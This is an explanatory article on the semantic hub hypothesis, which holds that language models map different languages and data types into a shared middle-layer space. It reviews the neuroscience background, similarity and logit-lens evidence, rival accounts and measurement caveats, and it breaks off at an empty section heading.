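# The semantic hub hypothesis for language models

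## What the hypothesis says

The semantic hub hypothesis is that a language model maps inputs of different kinds (sentences in different languages, computer code, arithmetic, images, sound) into one shared space in its middle layers. Under the hypothesis, inputs with the same meaning lie close together in that space, and the model does its main computation there before converting the result into the form the output requires, such as Chinese or Python. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) named the idea and stated it formally in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They call each kind of input a data type, so Chinese text, English text and photographs are three data types. The hypothesis also covers models with a dominant language, which is the language that makes up most of the training text and is usually English. Words of that language should serve as reference points in the shared space, even when the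 model is processing another data type.

### From a sentence to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Wu and colleagues illustrate their idea with the Chinese opening 这篇论文太难, "this paper is so hard to". A natural next word is 写, "write".

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example might become five tokens: 这 (this), 篇 (a measure word for texts), 论文 (paper), 太 (too) and 难 (hard). For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers learned during training. From then on, each position in the sentence has its own vector, and the vector at position t after layer ℓ is the hidden state h(t, ℓ).

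Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at 难 can reflect that the hard thing is a paper. Then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing hidden state instead of overwriting it, so vectors from early and late layers have the same length and can be compared.

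After the last layer, L, the model reads its prediction off the final position. It holds a matrix O with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. The dot product of the hidden state with an output embedding (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) gives that token a score, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

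p(next token) = softmax(O · h(t, L))

In the example 写 should come out near the top. The model adds a token to the text and starts again.

This process starts and ends in Chinese. The first vector at the final position is the one for 难, and the last has to favour 写 over "write". The hypothesis is about the vectors in between, whose form the architecture does not determine.

### The hub in the brain

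The word "hub" comes from neuroscience. In 2007 Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers argued that the human brain has a central hub for semantic memory, which is general knowledge of objects, words and facts rather than memory of particular events. Other regions, the spokes, each handle one sort of information. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* gives the example of an elephant. Separate regions handle its shape, colour, smell, way of moving and name, and the hub combines this information. The theory places the hub in the anterior temporal lobes, the front ends of the temporal lobes on both sides of the head.

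In their 2017 review, *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition*, Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that direct links between the spokes are enough. People meet information about one thing through different senses and at different times, and similarity in meaning does not follow in any simple way from similarity in look, sound or feel. For example, a prawn and a scallop share few visible features but are related in meaning. Neural network models with an intermediate hub can learn to group such things together.

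The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that wastes the anterior temporal lobes. On a drive through the countryside, one patient, Mr M, could still remind his wife where to turn, but then pointed at some sheep and asked her what they were. Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe a loss of knowledge that affects every modality and virtually every type of concept except simple numerical knowledge. Whatever the task, patients do worse with unfamiliar things, with untypical members of a category, and when they need specific knowledge (a poodle, not just a dog). Experiments on healthy volunteers provide similar evidence. Magnetic stimulation of the lateral anterior temporal lobe slowed semantic judgements across all categories, while stimulation of a parietal region that encodes how people handle objects hurt performance on man-made things in particular.

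Some critics of the theory favour "distributed-only" accounts, which have no hub, and Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, still call it controversial how the brain binds its scattered representations into one concept. Others accept the patients' losses but dispute which part of the brain is responsible. *The reading brain* mentions the argument that the deficits appear mainly once the disease has reached much of the temporal lobe beyond its front. Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, studied 32 patients with semantic dementia and 71 with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a related disease. Poor naming was associated with damage at the temporal pole, the very front of the lobe. But in semantic dementia, word understanding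 was more closely associated with damage further back, and Snowden and colleagues conclude that the anterior temporal lobe is not a semantic hub.

Teichmann and Nakamura (2026), in *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia*, point out that correlations between scans and test scores in patient studies of this kind cannot establish cause. They give more weight to magnetic stimulation, which in their account ties verbal meaning to the left anterior temporal lobe, and knowledge of visible objects to the right one with help from the left. There may also be several hubs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of event and object concepts in ventral anterior temporal lobe*, tested the dual-hub theory, in which the anterior temporal hub handles objects and a second hub, in the angular gyrus of the parietal lobe, handles events. *Task-Dependent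 Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing* favours a hierarchy of convergence zones, which may include the anterior temporal lobe.

Supporters of the hub have revised it and now describe it as graded. Its centre responds to all kinds of input, while its edges respond more to whichever sense they connect to most strongly. The preprint *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe* (Gonzalez Alam, Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues, 2026) compared the graded hub with a patchwork of discrete regions. The wiring of the area largely fitted the graded version, except in the regions nearest the midline of the brain. Few researchers now defend a uniform hub, and the graded one is a serious candidate, though questions remain about its borders.

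The function of the brain's hub carries over to language models. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* defines a modality-invariant brain region as one that responds with similar patterns to inputs with the same meaning, such as the word "cat" and a picture of a cat, and Wu and colleagues look for this property in hidden states. The anatomy does not carry over, because the brain's hub is a physical place that disease can damage while leaving much of the rest of the brain intact. A transformer's hub would be a stage of processing that every input passes through, in layers that apply the same weights to every data type. The contents differ too, since semantic dementia spares simple numbers, whereas Wu and colleagues count arithmetic among the inputs that reach the hub. The brain theory also has no counterpart to the landmarks in a dominant language.

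It also grew out of work on the senses, not on languages. In a recent attempt to fill that gap, *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) maps brain responses to Chinese, English and French into one semantic space. It reports that the relations among meanings persist across languages and people, although the response patterns themselves differ. This is a weaker result than similar response patterns would be. The analogy with the brain gives the hypothesis about language models its name and a motivation (Wu and colleagues remark that brains and models both have limited resources), but no finding about the temporal lobes could confirm or refute the hypothesis.

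### The formal statement

Let X_z be the set of items that data type z can supply. For Chinese these are Chinese tokens, and for images they are the possible colour values of a patch of pixels. Wu and colleagues define two functions for each data type. The encoding function M_z maps a sequence of items from X_z to a point in a space of meanings, S_z, and the verbalisation function V_z maps a point in S_z to a sequence of type z. A sensible way to continue a text w is to encode it as m_in = M_z(w), compute from m_in a representation m_out of what might follow, and produce V_z(m_out). In a transformer, the early layers would encode the text, the middle layers would compute m_out, and the last layers together with the output matrix O would verbalise it.

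These definitions don't specify whether the Chinese space and the English space are related. Under the hypothesis, they are the same space, and M maps 这篇论文太难 and "this paper is so hard to" to nearly the same point.

"Nearly the same" needs a measure. For the comparison of two hidden states Wu and colleagues use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

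where |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, since only direction counts.

In a space of thousands of dimensions a raw value such as 0.8 means little by itself. All the hidden states of a model may point in broadly the same direction, in which case two unrelated sentences also score high. Wu and colleagues therefore state the similarity test (their Equation 1) as a comparison. Let w be an input of one data type, w′ an input of another data type with the same meaning, and u an unrelated input of the same data type as w′:

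sim(M(w), M(w′)) > sim(M(w), M(u))

The Chinese opening should lie closer to its English translation than to some other piece of English. If translations scored 0.85 on average and random pairs 0.80, the finding would be the difference of 0.05. In practice, Wu and colleagues use the hidden state at the last token in place of M and repeat the measurement at every layer, so they observe which layers make up the hub rather than stipulating them.

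The choice of u makes the test fairly lenient. Both w′ and u are English, so any general difference between Chinese and English affects both sides of the comparison equally. A harder test would take u from Chinese. The English translation would then have to be more similar to w than a sentence that shares w's language but not its meaning. A model could pass the published test and still fail this one.

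The anchoring test (Equation 2) concerns the landmarks. Let τ⋆ be the next word in the dominant language, τ° the next word in the language of the input, and emb(τ) the output embedding of a word:

sim(M(w), emb(τ⋆)) > sim(M(w), emb(τ°))

Partway through an English-dominant model, the hidden state at 难 should be closer to "write" than to 写, although the model will go on to output 写. Closeness here is measured by the dot product, so the prediction can be tested by comparing probabilities. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state h, giving each word a probability from softmax(O · h). For two words with output embeddings o⋆ and o°, the ratio of these probabilities is exp(h · o⋆ − h · o°), so the English word is more probable exactly when its dot product with h is larger. Many models that accept images or sound have no output tokens for them, and therefore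 no τ°, so Wu and colleagues run only the similarity test on those models.

The landmark is the next word ("write"), not the word the model has just read ("hard"). A hidden state at the end of a sentence both summarises the preceding text and predicts what follows, so two translations may have similar hidden states partly because they are likely to continue the same way. High similarity at that position therefore doesn't show how much comes from a shared summary and how much from a shared prediction.

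### Similarity, anchoring and use

The hypothesis bundles together three claims that can come apart.

The similarity claim is that inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states in the middle layers, whatever their data type. The claim would be undermined if matching pairs were no closer than random pairs at any layer, or if they were closer only because they share surface features. For example, "5+3" and "five plus three" might be close only because the vectors for "5" and "five" are already close before the model computes anything. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared expressions with equal value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six".

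The anchoring claim is that hidden states in the middle layers are closer to words of the dominant language than to words of the input's own language. The claim would be false for an English-dominant model if its hidden states for Chinese input were closer to 写 than to "write" at every layer. Dominance in the training text would be the wrong explanation if English words were also closer in a Chinese-dominant model, but Wu and colleagues found that one such model, Baichuan-2, processed English through states closer to Chinese. They also found that translations can have similar hidden states without being anchored to a dominant language. This happened in BLOOM, a multilingual model with a more balanced training mix, where the words nearest to the shared states were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

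The use claim says that later layers use the shared representation to produce the output. Similar vectors could instead be a by-product of training that later layers don't depend on. Testing this requires changing the hidden states and observing what the model writes. For example, a researcher could add a steering vector, the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad", while the model continues a Spanish text. Evidence against the use claim would include finding that the English vector had no effect where a Spanish one worked, or that removing the shared part of the hidden states did not change the output. Even if the English vector works, the result needs careful interpretation, because the difference between "Bad" and "Good" may be parallel to that between "Malo" and "Bueno" simply because the vocabularies are aligned. For this reason, Wu and colleagues built their language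 steering vectors from intermediate hidden states rather than output embeddings.

A model can use a shared representation only if its vectors for different languages have something in common, but the vectors need not be very similar overall. A small shared component could determine the output even when most of each vector is language-specific and the cosine similarity is therefore low.

### Rival accounts

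Wu and colleagues describe an alternative in which a model might divide its vector space into separate subspaces, one for each data type, and process each input in its own subspace. If the subspaces are orthogonal, a Chinese and an English hidden state have a cosine similarity of zero whatever they mean, so translations are no more similar than random pairs. An English steering vector would push the hidden state in a direction that Spanish processing does not use. A reliable similarity gap between translations and random pairs rules out fully orthogonal subspaces, but not overlapping ones.

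The anchoring test cannot show whether the model translates into English, works in English and translates back. The test compares only two words, so "write" can beat 写 when both have tiny probabilities and the hidden state is close to neither. An earlier result by Wendler and colleagues may suggest translation: on simple word tasks, the hidden states of Llama-2, a model from Meta, passed through what they called an English space. Wu and colleagues write that an English-dominant model "thinks" in English, but they put the verb in quotation marks. Translation would also lose information that anchoring could preserve. Chinese has different everyday words for an elder brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟), while English usually uses "brother" for both. A model that passed everything through ordinary English would tend to lose the difference. If the model keeps such distinctions in layers where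 English words score higher than Chinese ones, then it is using English as a reference point in those layers rather than computing in it.

The mildest rival view is that models have a shared space but also carry language-specific information alongside it. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) takes this view, citing several earlier studies, and argues that multilingual models do not arrive at a fully neutral interlingua (a common in-between language). It describes language as a hierarchy of production rules in which languages share the upper, more abstract levels but not the lower ones, such as vocabulary and low-level syntax. It also states that similarity is greater between closely related languages, which would be unexpected if the middle layers were language-agnostic (the same whichever language the input is in).

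The model must keep some record of the language, because it has to output 写 rather than "write". That record need not be in the same vector, since later layers can retrieve it from earlier positions through attention. Whether it is in the same vector can be tested. If a simple classifier can identify the input language from a middle-layer hidden state, that state is not fully language-agnostic. Such a result would refute a strict reading of the hypothesis, but it would not affect the similarity test, because that test cancels out general differences between languages. The published formulation is therefore compatible with this rival, and the disagreement is over how much of the hidden state is shared across languages.

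### Separately trained models

The semantic hub hypothesis is easy to confuse with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which is that different models, trained on very different data, converge towards a shared representation of reality. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the models converge on language, and lists the semantic hub among such convergence hypotheses. But Wu and colleagues make a claim about what happens within a single model, and their evidence is of a different kind.

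Suppose one model processes only text and another only images, and both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "bridge". The distances between concepts can match perfectly across the two models even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other, which gives the same concept different coordinates in each. Researchers who compare separate models therefore look at relations within each model, or first fit a transformation that maps one space onto the other. Wu and colleagues compare coordinates directly, without a transformation. This makes sense because the same layers of one model produced both vectors, and the same later layers will process them.

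Neither claim implies the other. Two models trained on different kinds of data could converge on the same geometry even if a third model, trained on both kinds, represented them in separate subspaces. A model could also have a hub whose geometry no other model shares.

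## Measuring whether inputs with the same meaning look alike

The simplest way to look for a semantic hub is to give a model two inputs with the same meaning and compare the hidden states layer by layer. Wu and colleagues did this with translations, arithmetic, images, sounds, and sentences paired with formal descriptions of their meaning. In nearly every case, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, measured something different and found that sentences group by language at every layer, but the same vectors can show both patterns.

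### Translations, arithmetic and sentence structure

For the translation test, Wu and colleagues used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese newswire sentences. They ran the sentences through four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) each: the English-dominant Llama-2 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024), the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2 (2023), and the multilingual BLOOM (2022). They added "This represents" or its Chinese equivalent to the end of each sentence and used the hidden state at the last token to represent the whole sentence. Without this ending, a hidden state for Chinese text might look English only because the model was about to write English, since these models tend to switch back to their dominant language after a complete sentence.

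The raw cosine similarity between translations was high. Wu and colleagues then subtracted a baseline, the average similarity of non-matching pairs at the same layer. Translations were still more similar than non-matching pairs in BLOOM and the other models, most clearly in the middle layers.

The non-matching sentences were random, so most would have been about a different event. A model could therefore pass by representing only the topic, since a report about a flood and its translation are both about floods. The result shows that the middle layers share at least the topic across languages, but not that they share the details.

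The arithmetic experiment compared expressions in numerals with expressions in English words. There were 1,123 exact translations ("5+3" and "five plus three"), 13,293 pairs with the same value but different numbers ("5+3" and "two plus six"), and 1,247,836 pairs with different values. The exact translations had high similarity, but this could be simply because the vectors for "5" and "five" are similar. Pairs with the same value but different numbers are a better test, and they were also more similar than pairs with different values. However, this could be because expressions with equal values tend to contain numbers of similar size, while a random pair might match "5+3" with "ninety-one plus seven". Comparing sums that equal 8 with sums that equal 9 would be a harder test.

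For exact translations, the advantage over the baseline was large in the early-middle layers and fell gradually to near zero by the last layers, where "5+3" was hardly more similar to "five plus three" than to an unrelated expression. This fits the hypothesis, under which late layers convert a shared meaning into a particular notation. But the advantage seems to come somewhat earlier than for translated sentences, so the hub may occupy different layers for different data types.

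The most careful test used COGS, a set of synthetic English sentences that each come with a logical formula for their meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the formula lists Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme (the thing sold). Sentences were closer to their own formulas than to others, but a sentence and its formula share most of their words. To control for this, Wu and colleagues swapped the names in the formulas for 2,233 sentences with two names. The wrong formula then has the same words as the right one, so a model that represents only which words occur would do no better than chance. The sentences were still closer to the right formula. This also held in a further control, which shuffled the parts of the formula so that their order could not indicate which formula was right.

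BLOOM was the exception and did little better than chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that this kind of representation may depend on how capable the model is. BLOOM may also be bad at processing logical formulas. Either way, it passed the translation test but showed little sign of representing who did what to whom, so the name swap is better evidence of shared meaning than the translation result.

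Wu and colleagues also considered pairing Python functions with descriptions of what they do, but found that the correspondence was often too abstract and inexact to show up as similar hidden states. The evidence from text therefore covers close translations, short expressions and single sentences, but not whole programs.

### Sentences that stay near their own language

Martins and Dunn studied Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model that Meta released in 2024. They took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. For every sentence, they averaged the hidden states over its tokens and standardised these averages within each layer. They then averaged each language's sentence vectors to get a centre for that language, and checked which of the three centres each sentence was closest to. In a fully language-agnostic layer, the three versions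 of a sentence would be equally far from any given centre.

At layers 1, 8 and 16, about 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language's cluster. The lowest figure for any language at these layers was 98%, for Spanish at layer 8. Across all 16 layers the lowest was 96.5%, again for Spanish, at layer 2. A second corpus, of TED talks, gave slightly lower figures, with a minimum of 92% for French at layer 3. The clusters overlapped a little more at layer 8 than at layer 16, but sentences stayed grouped by language throughout the middle layers.

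Martins and Dunn also trained a logistic regression classifier to identify a sentence's language from its vector. They used about 5,000 sentences from each of roughly 200 languages and kept a fifth of the data for testing. The score was the macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each language and averages over languages, with 1 as a perfect score. It was 0.91 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88. Thai, the only language in the set that uses the Thai script, had nearly perfect scores, while Hindi, which shares the Devanagari script with several others, scored only 0.74 to 0.77. This suggests that the classifier relied partly on traces of the written characters. Such traces could easily survive into the middle layers, because layers only add to the hidden state, and an average over all tokens includes every word.

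Another of Martins and Dunn's results is a reason for some caution about the centres. They collected 70 strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), and made unambiguous versions by putting a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence in front. At layer 15, all of the strings were closest to the French centre, even those with clear Portuguese or Spanish context. The centres came from parliamentary speeches, so they may reflect sentence length or style as well as language.

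### How both results can hold

A toy example with three coordinates shows how the findings fit together. Let the first two coordinates stand for meaning and the third for language:

- English dog: (1, 0, 2)
- Chinese dog: (1, 0, −2)
- Chinese cat: (0, 1, −2)

Each vector has length √5, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by 5. English dog and Chinese dog score (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, while English dog and Chinese cat score −4/5 = −0.8. English dog is more similar to its translation than to the mismatched word, so the vectors pass the test of Wu and colleagues. But Chinese dog and Chinese cat score 4/5 = 0.8, so the vectors would fail the harder test, in which the unrelated input is also Chinese.

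If we add English cat, (0, 1, 2), the English centre is (0.5, 0.5, 2) and the Chinese centre is (0.5, 0.5, −2). All four words are closest to the centre of their own language, as in the results of Martins and Dunn. If we subtract each language's centre from its words, the English and Chinese words for dog both become (0.5, −0.5, 0) and have a similarity of 1. The original vectors already shared this meaning, but their different language coordinates lowered their similarity.

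Standardising the vectors also affects their similarity. The usual method rescales each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which turns English dog into (1, −1, 1) and Chinese dog into (1, −1, −1). The table gives the similarities in all three versions.

| Pair | Raw | Standardised | Language centres subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English dog, Chinese dog | −0.60 | 0.33 | 1 |
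| English dog, Chinese cat | −0.80 | −1 | −1 |
| Chinese dog, Chinese cat | 0.80 | −0.33 | −1 |
| English dog, English centre | 0.95 | 0.58 | undefined |
| English dog, Chinese centre | −0.74 | −0.58 | undefined |

In the standardised version, Chinese dog is closer to English dog than to Chinese cat, so even the harder test now succeeds. Yet every word is still closest to its own language's centre. Averaging over many sentences cancels their content, so the centres differ only in language, and a small but consistent language difference is enough to put nearly every sentence closer to its own language's centre. Martins and Dunn conclude that every layer is "dominated by linguistic rather than content-based information", but a figure of 99% shows only that language is recoverable. They do accept that their results leave room for language-agnostic concepts in the middle layers.

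Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, tested whether a real model has a structure like the one in the toy example. The model was a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's system for translating among 200 languages, and the data were 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. Mathewson described the vector v(c, g) for concept c in language g with an additive model:

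v(c, g) = m + a(c) + b(g) + r(c, g)

Here m is the mean of all the vectors. The concept part a(c) is the average vector for that concept across languages, minus m. The language shift b(g) is the average vector for that language across concepts, minus m. The residual r(c, g) is whatever remains. In the toy example m is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the concept part for dog is (0.5, −0.5, 0), the shift for English is (0, 0, 2), and the residual is zero.

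For words given on their own, the concept part explained 44.7% of the variance in NLLB-200's vectors, the language shift 25.7% and the residual 29.6%. Mathewson then divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between different languages' words for the same concept. The ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 from shuffling the concept labels. Subtracting one overall mean raised it to 1.76, and subtracting each language's own mean raised it to 2.46. The improvement was slightly larger (from 1.15 to 2.60) when Mathewson compared only languages with different scripts, so shared spelling can't explain it.

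The real vectors match less closely than the toy ones. After the subtraction, words for the same concept still had an average cosine distance of 0.411, or a similarity of about 0.59 instead of 1. NLLB-200 is also a translation system, so its training encourages a shared representation more directly than next-word prediction does.

Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, found a similar pattern in four models that do predict the next word: Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 4 E4B. The test set had 1,200 sentences about 40 properties, such as being hot, in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. Godoy Ortiz checked whether sentences about the same property, whatever their languages, were always more similar on average than sentences about related properties, and whether those were more similar than sentences from different domains. Under raw cosine similarity, this ordering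 held at only two layers, both in Gemma. It began to appear once Godoy Ortiz removed the four directions in which the vectors varied most, which mostly reflected features such as language.

The removal also made it easier to find matching sentences. Given a sentence in one language and 40 candidates in another, a search using vectors from halfway through Llama 3.2 3B ranked a match first 22.5% of the time with the raw vectors and 60.8% after the removal. Chance is 2.5%, so even the search with raw vectors did well above chance, although their overall arrangement followed language. Both patterns occur in the same models, which is good evidence that the results of Wu and colleagues and of Martins and Dunn are compatible in practice.

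*LASA* (2026) describes a "semantic bottleneck", an intermediate layer where sentences group more by meaning than by language even before any such correction. It reports that sentences separate by language in the early and late layers. The bottleneck conflicts with Godoy Ortiz's raw results, though the models, sentences and grouping scores differ. The more stable finding is that the middle layers reflect both meaning and language, while which of the two dominates seems to depend on the model and the measure.

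### What similarity scores cannot show

Subtracting a baseline, as Wu and colleagues did, only partly corrects for vectors that crowd around one direction. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. If we add 5 to the third coordinate of each, their similarity rises to 25/26, or about 0.96. An identical pair would score 1, so after we subtract the baseline of 0.96, a perfect match scores only 0.04. If we add 1 instead of 5, a perfect match scores 0.5 after the subtraction. A peak in the middle layers could therefore arise partly because the vectors are less crowded there.

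The scale of similarity changed between the last two layers of NLLB-200's encoder (the half that reads the input). The distance between different concepts grew by 47% and the distance within concepts grew by 45%, so the concepts were about as easy to tell apart as before. The average similarity of words for the same concept therefore fell from 0.86 to 0.80 without a loss of shared meaning.

Analysts can correct for crowding by removing the strongest directions, but they have to choose how many to remove. In Gemma, Godoy Ortiz found 12 layers with the expected ordering after removing four directions, 6 after removing six, and 17 after removing ten. Whether looser paraphrases look alike also depends on the distance measure. Godoy Ortiz also used Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the vectors vary along it, so that minor directions count as much as major ones. By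 this measure, close translations were the nearest pairs, but looser paraphrases of the same property were farther apart than sentences about unrelated subjects.

Some measures avoid the problem of language shifts by comparing neighbourhoods. For example, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* uses Information Imbalance, which finds each sentence's nearest neighbour among the English vectors and checks how highly that neighbour's translation ranks among the Polish ones. A score of 0 means that the neighbourhoods match perfectly, and 1 means that they are unrelated. Moving every Polish vector by the same amount doesn't change the score, because all distances are measured within one language. By this measure, English and Polish were most similar in the middle layers of the open model OLMo-3-7B.

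But neighbourhoods can match even if the two languages occupy separate subspaces. In the same paper's theoretical networks, English-like and Polish-like vectors stay perpendicular, yet similarity still rises in the middle layers. The paper therefore distinguishes similarity from alignment. The semantic hub hypothesis needs alignment, which requires both languages to encode the same information along the same directions.

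One test of alignment is to train a classifier on one language and apply it unchanged to another. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) did this with a Gemma model, using English as the reference and a classifier that identified the type of entity a text was about. Chance accuracy was 25%. At layer 19 the accuracy was 71% for Danish, 61% for Swahili, 54% for Amharic and 26% for Yoruba. By layer 59 all four were between 27% and 32%. The amount of training data, tokenisation or translation quality might explain the differences between languages. Results for English and Chinese clearly aren't representative of every language.

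Different measures can give very different results for one pair of languages. In the same study, English and Swahili scored 0.69 on SVCCA and 0.77 on Procrustes, two measures that first fit a transformation between the languages. But the direction separating "Africa" from "West" in Swahili was 75 degrees from the English one, a cosine similarity of only 0.26.

Researchers also have to decide which hidden state represents a sentence. Wu and colleagues used the last token, while Martins and Dunn averaged over all tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) also averages, on the grounds that this captures the whole text's meaning even when languages split it into tokens very differently. An average keeps more of the individual words, whereas the last token reflects more of what the model is about to write. Godoy Ortiz found the expected ordering by meaning at 21% of Pythia's layers with averages and at none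 with the last token. In Gemma, the share of layers was higher with the last token.

The surrounding text also affects the result. When Mathewson placed each foreign word in an English sentence ("I saw a ... near the river") and measured only that word, the language shift fell from 25.7% to 3.8% of the variance. A study that used only the English frame would have found almost no language shift.

Word overlap is easier to control for. Among 92 languages written in the Latin script, Mathewson found that similar spelling explained only about 1% of the differences in how well concepts matched across languages, though international loanwords such as "coffee" and "radio" had an inflated similarity of 0.89. The name swap by Wu and colleagues controls for overlap more directly, because the right and wrong formulas contain the same words. Their translation test has no equivalent control, and the English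 and Chinese versions of a news story could share names or numerals.

Finally, information can be present in a hidden state without the model using it. In the toy example, a later layer that read only the first two coordinates would treat both dogs identically, while one that read only the third would receive the language but no information about the animal. The similarity scores would be the same for both layers. Martins and Dunn call their clusters initial evidence that the model uses language-specific information in its middle layers, but they did not alter that information and observe the output. Wu and colleagues' similarity results have the same limitation.

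## Reading intermediate layers as words

Similarity scores compare hidden states with one another, whereas the anchoring claim is about how close hidden states lie to words. The usual instrument for testing it is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Its full formula is:

p(next token) = softmax(O · norm(h(t, ℓ)))

The norm is the rescaling that many models apply just before the output matrix O. At an intermediate layer, the formula gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

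### From "fleur" to 花

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama-2, which Meta trained on text that was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words with Chinese translations and then breaks off after a fifth French word:

Français: "fleur" - 中文: "

In this French-to-Chinese translation prompt, the label 中文 means "Chinese", so the next token should be 花, "flower". In the early layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the lens returns nothing sensible at the final position. From about the middle layers on, the top word is the English "flower", even though the prompt contains no English. In the last few layers 花 overtakes it, and the model outputs 花.

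To measure this over many prompts, Wendler and colleagues needed words whose language was unmistakable. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, and found 139. They also tested German, French and Russian, leaving out words that began with the same token as their English translations (French "photographier" and English "photograph" both begin with "photo"). The model had to translate words, repeat a word, and fill a gap in a sentence.

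In the translation and gap-filling tasks, all three sizes of Llama-2 went through the same phases. These are the figures for translation into Chinese in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
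| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. A uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits, so the lens's predictions in the first half of the model are close to random guesses. One or two bits correspond to a choice among two to four equally likely words.

Token energy, E, measures how much of a hidden state points towards output embeddings at all:

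E² = (average cos² between h and each output embedding) / (average cos² between pairs of output embeddings)

A typical output embedding has a token energy of 100%. If the model had replaced its hidden state with the embedding of "flower", token energy should have been near that level, but it was only about 20% in the layers where the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The rest of the hidden state could hold context, or the fact that the answer must be in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that is biased towards English. But the low token energy is only modest evidence against literal translation, because it was still just 30% in the last layer, where the hidden state certainly encoded a Chinese word.

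A toy version of their account has three coordinates: one for the concept "flower", one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for everything else. Let the output embedding of "flower" be (0.8, −0.6, 0) and that of 花 be (0.6, 0.8, 0). English has the larger concept coordinate because, on this account, the training data contained much more English. Leaving out the rescaling, a middle-layer state of (10, 0, 30) has dot products of 8 with "flower" and 6 with 花, so the lens makes "flower" e², or about 7.4, times as probable, even though the state's language coordinate is zero. If later layers change the state to (10, 5, 0), the scores become 5 and 10, and 花 becomes more probable. The lens's top word would then change from English to Chinese, although the state's language coordinate was never negative.

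The main exception was the repetition task in Chinese, where the Chinese word rose at the same time as the English one or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English may be weaker where a language has its own tokens. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. But in their appendix, Estonian also overtook English in the intermediate layers when the 7-billion-parameter model repeated words, even though only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token. Copying may need less of the concept space than translation does.

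### Ordinary text in four models

Wu and colleagues tested whether the pattern also holds in ordinary text. They gave 1,000 openings from Chinese Wikipedia to Llama-3 8B and compared the probability of the actual next Chinese token with that of its English translation (or the translation's first token). In the early layers, neither token was more probable than a random one. After layer 17, the English token was much more probable than the Chinese one, and it remained more probable until layer 31, near the end of the model.

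This compares just two tokens per opening, so Wu and colleagues also estimated the language of the lens's whole prediction. From a large web corpus they calculated how strongly each token w indicates each language z, which gives p(z | w). For example, "the" would count almost entirely as English. They then weighted these values by the lens's probabilities:

p(z | h) ∝ Σ_w p(z | w) · p_lens(w | h)

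On 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, the English-dominant models showed English in the intermediate layers and the language of the input at the end. Versions with 70 billion parameters behaved much like the small ones. In the same analysis, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2 showed Chinese in the intermediate layers instead. This is the best evidence that the training mix, rather than some special property of English, determines which language appears in those layers.

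The lens showed no clear intermediate language in BLOOM. A balanced training mix may leave the hub not tied to any one language, or the lens may fail on this model. *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025) cites tests by Belrose and colleagues in which the lens gave no meaningful results for BLOOM and some other models, with the top word often a copy of the input token. The meaningless symbols that Wu and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence about BLOOM's internal representations.

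### Numerals and Python

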